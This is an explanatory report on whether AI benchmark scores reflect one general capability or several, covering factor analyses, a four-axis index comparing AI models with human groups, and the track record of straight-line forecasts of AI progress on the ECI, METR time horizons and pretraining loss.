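The idea of a single intelligence score comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component, a single score calculated from all the tests, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's results. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes this correlation. The component may only summarise many overlapping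 abilities, just as average income summarises people's earnings without causing them.

### General capability and “Claudiness”

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the ECI. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. It gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and game-playing, so it looks like general capability.

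The second component is much weaker, and only about as large as chance might produce. It gives positive weights to tests of acting as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so this component may reflect one company's priorities. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025, so Claude's weaknesses may be different now.

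Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of the five most similar models. This may have made the table look more orderly than a complete one would.

Models that rank high on one benchmark also tend to rank high on others, which again suggests a common scale. For pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI compared the rankings of the models tested on both and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as useful for predicting its rank on a coding test as its rank on another coding test.

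Other studies have found a larger first component than Epoch AI did. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's 2024 study found one that accounted for 66% of the variation. Krakauer got 90% from a much smaller set of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) got 75% using factor analysis, a related method for separating what tests share from what is peculiar to each. The most recent of these studies, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), got 79% from a July 2026 leaderboard on which the same model can appear several times with different settings.

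| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The choice of tests probably explains some of the differences, because similar tests give more similar results. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, science, mathematics or programming, whereas Epoch AI's also cover video and computer use.

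### Why progress makes abilities look connected

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Foot size should be a poor predictor of reading ability among children who are all exactly ten.

AI models also differ in age, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark's results tend to agree more closely with those of other benchmarks when its models were released over a long period. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any sensible test would rank the oldest below the newest. Rankings have more room to differ between tests when a benchmark covers only one year's models.

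This effect can be large. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% on all of them, and the remaining variation were unrelated across benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks would still have a correlation of 0.6. The first component would then account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the variation. A share as large as Ilić and Gignac's could therefore arise even if being good at mathematics for a model of its age did not predict being good at programming.

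But the trend explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted it from the scores, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of what the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of that fall is very uncertain and the data are compatible with a small rise. Both results suggest that models that are good for their age at one thing tend to be good for their age at others. One reason may be that companies release small, cheap models as well as large ones. Zhu reports that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size.

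Whether to subtract the trend depends on the question. As Zhu points out, the trend includes real progress, so someone asking whether the models of 2026 are better than those of 2023 should leave it in. The trend tells a company little about which of two models released in the same month to choose, and it doesn't show that one underlying ability produces all the scores.

### What happened when reasoning models arrived

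Krakauer thinks AI models became less alike in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models. To test this, he grouped the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
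| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, developers at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so all abilities rose together. They then began to specialise and gave models tools such as code interpreters, so the abilities no longer rose together.

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores are. Krakauer acknowledges that he has too few models to test this result statistically. In the analyses large enough to test, no second component was larger than chance could explain. When he pooled all the models instead of splitting them by period, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

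Some of the fall in correlation could also come from models nearing the maximum score. If three models score 95%, 96% and 97% on an easy test, their order may depend on a few badly worded questions and so not match their order on a harder test. The correlation between the tests then falls even if the models' abilities are as closely connected as before. Several of these benchmarks were already easy for the best models by late 2024.

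Krakauer also argues that the general component hides trade-offs. When he removed it from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks became negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. But removing the component would produce a figure like this even if there were no trade-offs. The component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary equally across the five benchmarks, the average correlation has to be −0.25.

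The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. MATH scores still correlated with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K scores with HumanEval scores. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate abilities, but 19 models are too few to establish it.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same correlations. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely different work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores rise together.

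Suppose a company hires chemists, lawyers and programmers to write training problems for its next model, and each group's problems improve only one ability. The new model beats the old one at chemistry, law and programming, just as it would if the company had raised a single general ability. Subtracting the trend over time doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a company with a bigger budget can hire more of all three groups and beat its rivals at all three subjects. Benchmark scores show which abilities rose together, but not whether the model would have improved at law if the company had hired only chemists.

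AlphaGo was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else, which fits a contingent world. Early language models fit a deep world, because they learned only to predict text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a company that had put most of its effort into agentic coding did not automatically get a model that was exceptional at maths. The money that developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although training on that data could also improve other abilities.

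As with realism and pluralism, tasks that developers never had in mind would help decide between the two worlds. But outsiders can't tell which tasks those are, because they don't know what is in the training data. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to new benchmarks if the best models do badly on them.

The answer matters for the steady-trend and self-driven-path claims. Progress could remain broad in either world as long as investment continues. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so a fall in investment would slow progress on all of them. If a developer stopped working on biology, its models' biology scores would stop rising. In the deep world, those scores would keep rising as long as the developer improved its models at anything.

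### What one score leaves out

Even if most of the variation lies along one line, the rest may be useful. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on paid or agentic work, the average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. One number therefore predicts most of the variation, at least for tests that resemble those already in the set. Methods based on decision trees did better with the single average than with the three factors, so the four-point gain also depended on the prediction method.

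In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models. They compared six structures and preferred one that combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-back answers better than a single factor did. They also found that as models grow, performance can improve on one benchmark while worsening on another. However, many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

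Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities AI models have. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that an analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu cites another that found eight factors in 60 models. The ADeLe Team, a research group that favours a fixed list of 18 abilities, says the results vary partly because AI models change so quickly. These factor analyses look for abilities that explain why some models score higher than others, so they miss any ability that every model in the sample has, or that none has.

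An analysis of AI models alone cannot detect an ability that they all lack, which is a serious problem for comparing AI with people. If no current model could remember what it did last week, for example, the analysis would find no memory factor, however much memory mattered. Adding people to the data would reveal one.

The fixed list avoids this problem because its designers decide in advance what to look for. Experts wrote a scale for each ability, and every task gets a rating for how much of each ability it demands. Researchers can then compare a model's profile with the demands of a task it has never tried. The ADeLe Team reports that, for unfamiliar kinds of task, when given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the method assigns the first a higher chance of success about 73–85% of the time, depending on the model. But the oldest version of the list dates from early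 2025, its results cover only models no newer than that, and the choice of abilities is partly a judgement.

### Putting people on the scale

Comparing people with AI models is a useful test of a common scale because no AI company chose people's abilities. If a single ability determined how well both perform, one ranking should fit both. If it doesn't, a single ability might still determine how well language models perform, but the ECI would be a poor guide to when AI will match people.

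The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added people to an index like the ECI. In its rebuilt single-scale version, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed many of the tests on which people beat AI. One of the eight was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

If a single ability score could rank AI models and people, whoever had the higher score should do better on both science questions and puzzles. Skilled people without training in the relevant science got 22% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing among four options, but science graduates got 98% on the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. Many AI models are much better at the science questions than at the puzzles. A single score can't account for a person doing better than a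 model on the puzzles and worse on the science questions.

In September 2026 the lab therefore published an index with four ability scores, or axes, for each test-taker. The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts. In essence, the expected score on a benchmark is

$$g + (1-g)\,\sigma\big(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d\big)$$

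- $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the test-taker's four abilities.
- $a_1$ to $a_4$ are how much each ability counts on that benchmark.
- $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty.
- $g$ is the score a test-taker would get by guessing, such as 25% with four options.
- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

Suppose a person's ability is 2 at puzzles and −2 at science, while a model's is −1 at puzzles and 2 at science. Each test depends on only one of these abilities and has a difficulty of 0.

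| | Puzzle test, no guessing | Science test with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 88% | 34% |
| Model | 27% | 91% |

The formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. That is reasonable for an exam with many kinds of question, but less so for a long job where one weakness can ruin the result. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but couldn't get the calculation to converge on an answer.

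To check the index, the lab estimated how well it would predict scores not used to fit it. Four axes did much better than one, by about thirty times the statistical uncertainty, and also better than three. But the comparison included the tests that people find easy, so a single scale was bound to do badly. The result doesn't show that four axes would have a similar advantage in ranking only AI models. Predicting missing scores is also easier than predicting the abilities of future models, and the lab hasn't yet checked its forecasts by fitting the index to older data.

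### How much the axes depend on assumptions

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker. With so few scores, different sets of abilities can explain the same results, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of four axes. The lab needed two further assumptions to get consistent axes. It required the calculation to rate experts at least as high as skilled generalists, and committees at least as high as their members, on every ability. It also assumed that each new model in a series would probably be better than the last, though the data could override this.

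The four axes that emerged make sense. They cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks such as fixing software or completing freelance projects), and older question-and-answer tests. The lab makes no forecasts for the last axis because developers have stopped giving those tests to their best models.

The human scores are weak evidence. The figure for average people on VPCT, one of the three benchmarks that define the puzzle axis, comes from three volunteers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the "skilled generalist" is a computer science student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the "domain expert" is a student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

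The lab's list of human scores has bigger gaps too, with none for experts on the three puzzle benchmarks and none for anyone on the three benchmarks that define agentic work. The lab has to infer these abilities from other tests and from the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists. It mostly assumes, for example, that a chemistry professor is good at abstract puzzles, which may well be true.

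### When AI passes people on each axis

The lab forecast when AI will pass each group by extending the recent rate of improvement of the best models on each axis. Six of the ten runs placed people similarly. The other four fit the scores equally well but placed people much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on puzzles.

| Axis | Best AI in late August 2026, in six runs | Forecast from those runs | The other four runs |
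|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine groups of people | Already passed | Almost the same |
| Agentic work | About level with skilled generalists | Passes committees of experts by mid-2027 | AI soon passes every group |
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Reaches experts by spring 2027 and passes top performers by mid-2028 | AI is still below average people |

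The runs give different answers on whether AI has passed the average person at puzzles. Even for the six runs that give the same answer, the 95% ranges for the dates are several years wider than the spread of the central estimates.

Results since August may already have overtaken the puzzle forecast. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the puzzles. The lab's figure for average people on that test is 60%, which makes the four runs that put AI below them harder to believe. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that OpenAI's previous model usually solved the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person.

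Much smaller systems have improved too. The best entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model and only four graphics processors. Separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked their answers.

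These results don't prove that AI has passed experts at abstract reasoning. The lab has no expert scores on ARC-AGI-2, and a panel of ordinary people solved nearly all the puzzles. Competitors also built their systems for this test, so their scores may have risen without much improvement in other kinds of visual reasoning. If the best models have improved as much on VPCT and on puzzles that nobody has trained for, the lab's puzzle axis measures a real ability, and the lab forecast progress that was too slow. If not, the axis combines skills that developers can improve separately.

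### What “human level” can mean

A single scale would give one date for AI reaching the level of a given group of people, but with several axes the date depends on how many of them AI must pass the group on. If passing experts on any one of the lab's axes is enough, AI had reached the expert level by August 2026, because of its science scores. If AI must pass them on science, agentic work and puzzles, the lab's central forecast is around the first half of 2027. The same standard for top performers gives mid-2028 at the earliest. An average across the axes would give a date in between, but someone would first have to decide how much a puzzle counts compared with a chemistry question.

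The date for science could be much earlier. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says that every model on this axis since 2023 has been above the human baselines, but it thinks the tests mainly reward knowing facts from a whole field. A language model that has read about every branch of chemistry can outscore an expert in one branch without being a better chemist. In its earlier work, the lab explained that a model at "Domain Expert" level matches experts' accuracy only on these particular sets of questions.

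If the forecasts for all three axes prove right, AI's abilities will therefore never have been much like a person's. By the time it catches up with experts on the last axis, it will have been ahead of them on another for perhaps four years. As Schneider feared, anyone who waits for AI to be roughly as good as people at everything before taking its abilities seriously will have waited too long. It would also be premature to conclude that AI can do scientists' jobs because it beats them at answering questions.

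An AI could surpass the best people on every axis in the lab's index without matching people in general. It could still be unable to look after a child or repair a boiler, for example. The OECD's indicators of AI capability use nine separate scales for progress towards "full human equivalence", including social interaction, creativity, handling objects and robotic intelligence, and the lab's axes hardly cover some of these.

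Good's argument and *AI 2027* rely on a narrower claim, about human-level ability at designing AI. The objections above don't undermine that claim, but none of the lab's axes measures this ability directly. The agentic axis is probably the closest, and it also has the fewest human scores.

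## How well straight-line forecasts have predicted AI progress

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated when AI would pass each group of people by extending recent rates of improvement. These estimates deserve trust only if similar forecasts have come true before. The best AI scores have tended to rise in a fairly straight line for a year or two at a time, so short-range forecasts have often been accurate. But the rate changed sharply in 2024, and straight-line forecasts made before then now look far too low.

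### Eight curves on four measures

A close fit to past scores is weak evidence that progress follows a particular curve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that anyone who splits a trend line in two can use the extra freedom to fit the last point exactly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes built for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In the table, $y$ is the score, $t$ is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

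| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Progress has a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have a constant rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Progress speeds up, but less and less |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
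| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | The rate keeps rising, faster or slower depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The score becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

For the time horizon, a constant rate means doubling at regular intervals.

The researchers tested the curves as a forecaster would use them. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later models' scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curve and repeated the test. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on how well they predicted the following six months, using a measure of error that penalises large misses heavily. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies have been releasing models more often,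 which can make progress look faster than it is. Their main conclusions were the same each time.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves also did well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but not that it sped up only once. Long-range forecasts depend heavily on which model is right, because progress has been steady again since 2024, at a higher rate, under the reasoning split but is still speeding up under the accelerating curves.

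"Reasoning" is also a label for several changes that developers made within a few months of each other. They did more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under these limits. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

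The three measures that sped up are not fully independent. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, and Epoch AI cautions that all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and computers can check the answers automatically, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. If the ECI and the time horizon share the measurement flaw that Lewis suspects, their agreement would confirm very little.

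Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate when computers can check the results. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), METR researchers collected records of improvements to algorithms for seven problems, including playing chess, multiplying matrices and training a small language model quickly. Computers can check most of these improvements, and AI had contributed to two of the seven records. None of the records showed a clear change of slope by August 2026, although discoveries in mathematics and discoveries of software security flaws had sped up.

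### A forecast for November 2026

Epoch AI returned to the ECI with data from September 2026. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 2.16 years later, so the two rates give these forecasts for the best score at that time:

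$$137 + 14 \times 2.16 \approx 167 \qquad\qquad 137 + 6 \times 2.16 \approx 150$$

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The faster line was 7 points too low, or about six months behind. The slower line was 24 points too low and wouldn't have reached 174 until late 2030.

Nobody could have made the better forecast in September 2024, because the rate of 14 points a year was calculated from the scores of models released up to June 2026. A fairer test is to draw a line through two early models and see how well it predicts a later one. The table shows the results of this test for Claude Fable 5, which had the best score in June 2026.

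| Models that define the line | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 135.9 | 162.5 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 162.4 | 162.5 |

Both rows use the same method, but only the first forecast extends a line across the change in 2024. The near-perfect result in the second row is partly luck. If we had used OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 instead of o1-mini, the forecast would have been 159.6. That is still only 3 points off, compared with nearly 27 in the first row.

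Past scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In its earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, they score 153.1 and 153.3, which reverses their order. Some of this difference arises because the earlier analysis also included models from before 2023. A change of about one point hardly affects a forecast two years ahead, but it can create or remove an apparent speed-up that depends on the last few models.

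The date of the 2024 change is also uncertain. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines. The best fit had them meeting in April 2024, with the rate rising from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out. This may be because connected lines can't represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start early to be high enough by the time of the jump.

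### One company's trend at a time

A line through the best scores follows whichever company is ahead. Of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026, OpenAI made ten. On the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, its pseudonymous author points out that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

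Anthropic's best score from Epoch AI rose by 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 25 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 a year later.

Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help its staff write code, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, Anthropic's rate of progress should now be steady, and the industry has not doubled its speed twice. If AI agents are responsible, the rate should keep rising as they improve. A year of scores from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the two lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

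### METR's falling doubling time

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. From this it forecast that "within 5 years" AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month (quoted in Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026).

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded its task set to 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimates for recent years became much shorter. METR's estimates fell again in February as newer models were included, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*.

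| Doubling time in days | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| New tasks, January 2026 | 196 | 131 | 89 |
| New tasks, February 2026 | 183 | 123 | – |

The latest estimate is that the time horizons of models since 2023 have doubled about every four months. The true doubling time may be slightly longer, because the estimate was made before March, when METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons.

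The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 mostly because METR changed the tasks. On the new set, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one made the line steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks are better but have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over two years, a forecast using the 165-day doubling time has the horizon growing about 21-fold, while one using 131 days has it growing about 48-fold.

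Estimates from short periods are even less reliable. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months before February 2026. If that rate lasted a year, the horizon would grow about 260-fold.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast how long the best time horizon would be at the end of 2026. She had to choose which trend to extend. On METR's new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes when it came out in November 2025. Extending each of the January doubling times from that point gives very different results:

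| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 45 hours |
| 89 days | 122 hours |

Cotra began with the long-run trend, which implied a little less than 20 hours on the figures she used. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the newer model's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra concluded that her forecast had been too low.

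Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few tasks that long. But if it was roughly right, even a return to doubling every seven months would have led to about 35 hours by the end of the year, near the top of her range. She knew the data well and had already adjusted her forecast upwards, so someone who just extended the long-run line would have done worse.

Nobody can properly score her forecast, however, because her median was 24 hours and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If a model completes nearly every task, its estimated horizon is longer than almost all the tasks and depends on a handful of failures. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest.

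In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, METR's researchers acknowledged that measurement was becoming more difficult. Forecasts have also become more ambitious. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI calculated that, if the trend continued, AI systems would complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028, two years before METR's original deadline. Researchers will need much longer test tasks to check that forecast.

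### How the method shapes the trend

Some of the regularity in these charts comes from how analysts draw them. Epoch AI and METR usually fit their trends to models that set a record on release, and a series of records cannot fall. Suppose a company released ten equally good models whose measured scores differed only by chance. On average, about three of them would set a record, counting the first, so the chart would show progress even though the models had not improved.

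This effect is too small to explain the main trend. The 90% range for a recent model's ECI typically extends only a few points either side of the estimate, while the best score rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and June 2026. The effect could matter more for claims about the past few months, because a single lucky score may be the only evidence of a change.

The trend also depends on which models are plotted. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a chart of the company's own version of the ECI, with a trend that steepened to 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the chart without trend lines, with only public models, and with only models of a similar size. One of these versions suggested instead that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with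 no change of speed afterwards, but a jump followed by a moderate speed-up also fit the data quite well.

It is even harder to estimate when a trend will end. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR doesn't fit such a curve because it has seen no sign of growth in time horizons slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the final level. That is a sensible reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it also means we can't use the data to estimate how far away one is.

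### The break in pretraining loss

If progress depended on a single process, we might expect that process to follow a steady trend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed tracking pretraining, which trains a model to predict a very large body of data. He argued that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this training, and he published OpenAI's record of how well its models make these predictions.

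The measure is pretraining loss, the average of

$$-\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 80% would have a loss of 0.22. Lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express the same thing, and is 2 for the first model and 1.25 for the second.

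OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

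Standard scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs, would suggest a slowdown. In these formulas, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If that fraction is 20%, an avoidable loss of 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. A company that increased its computing power by the same factor each year should therefore see its loss fall by less each year. To make the loss fall faster, it would have to increase computing power much more quickly or find better methods.

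The LessWrong user gw, on *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks progress sped up because OpenAI fixed the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow stretch was as unusual as the fast one, and the average over the whole period, a little under 0.05 a year, may be a better guide to the future than either. gw's explanation seems at least as plausible as the idea that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Loss curves from other companies would help decide between the two, because a stall at OpenAI shouldn't affect its rivals.

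Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the break is probably real but reports other doubts about it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a product of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. OpenAI has also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score.

OpenAI's loss curve shows that the steady rise in the ECI did not come from steady progress in pretraining. As Mowshowitz notes, the company's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the ECI of its models rose from 126 to 153. Most of that gain must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. For example, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability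 scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, but warned that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but METR found no matching change in the trend of the ECI or its own index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, a gain that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

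The ECI can keep rising in a straight line while one kind of progress stalls and another surges. A trend may therefore continue after one source of improvement runs out, as Kurzweil expects of computing, but only if developers find another source in time, and forecasters can't tell from the line whether they will. A forecast of a model's loss is also little help in predicting what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's chart.

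### Whether anyone could have foreseen the breaks

Epoch AI publishes a central forecast for the next record-setting model, with a 90% range around it. The range allows for errors in the scores and for models' scatter around the line, but not for a change in the line itself. Judged against this range, the break of 2024 was not clear at first. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored 137, which was very good but still within the range for non-reasoning models, whose upper limit was about 138. Three months later, o1 scored 143, well above the limit of about 139. Epoch AI calculated the range with data from later models, which makes the break look a little easier to spot than it was at the time.

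METR's original report of March 2025 noted that time horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024. But the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this, and that better evidence didn't arrive until January 2026. Even then, the post considered a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year.

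Claude Fable 5.2 is in much the same position as o1-mini was. The central forecast for early November, based on Epoch AI's data through August 2026, was about 168, with an upper limit of about 174. Fable 5.2 scored about 174. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with it, so the score is probably not a fluke. But two models at the edge of the range are not enough to show whether the trend has broken again or the high scores are a temporary variation.

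People who knew what the developers were doing had a better chance of foreseeing the breaks than people who had only the scores. Before the first reasoning models came out, OpenAI's staff knew the company was training them. If gw is right about pretraining, outsiders also knew OpenAI was having trouble with it, and could have guessed that solving the problem would bring a sudden improvement. This counts against the strongest form of the steady-trend claim, that past scores contain all the information a forecaster needs.

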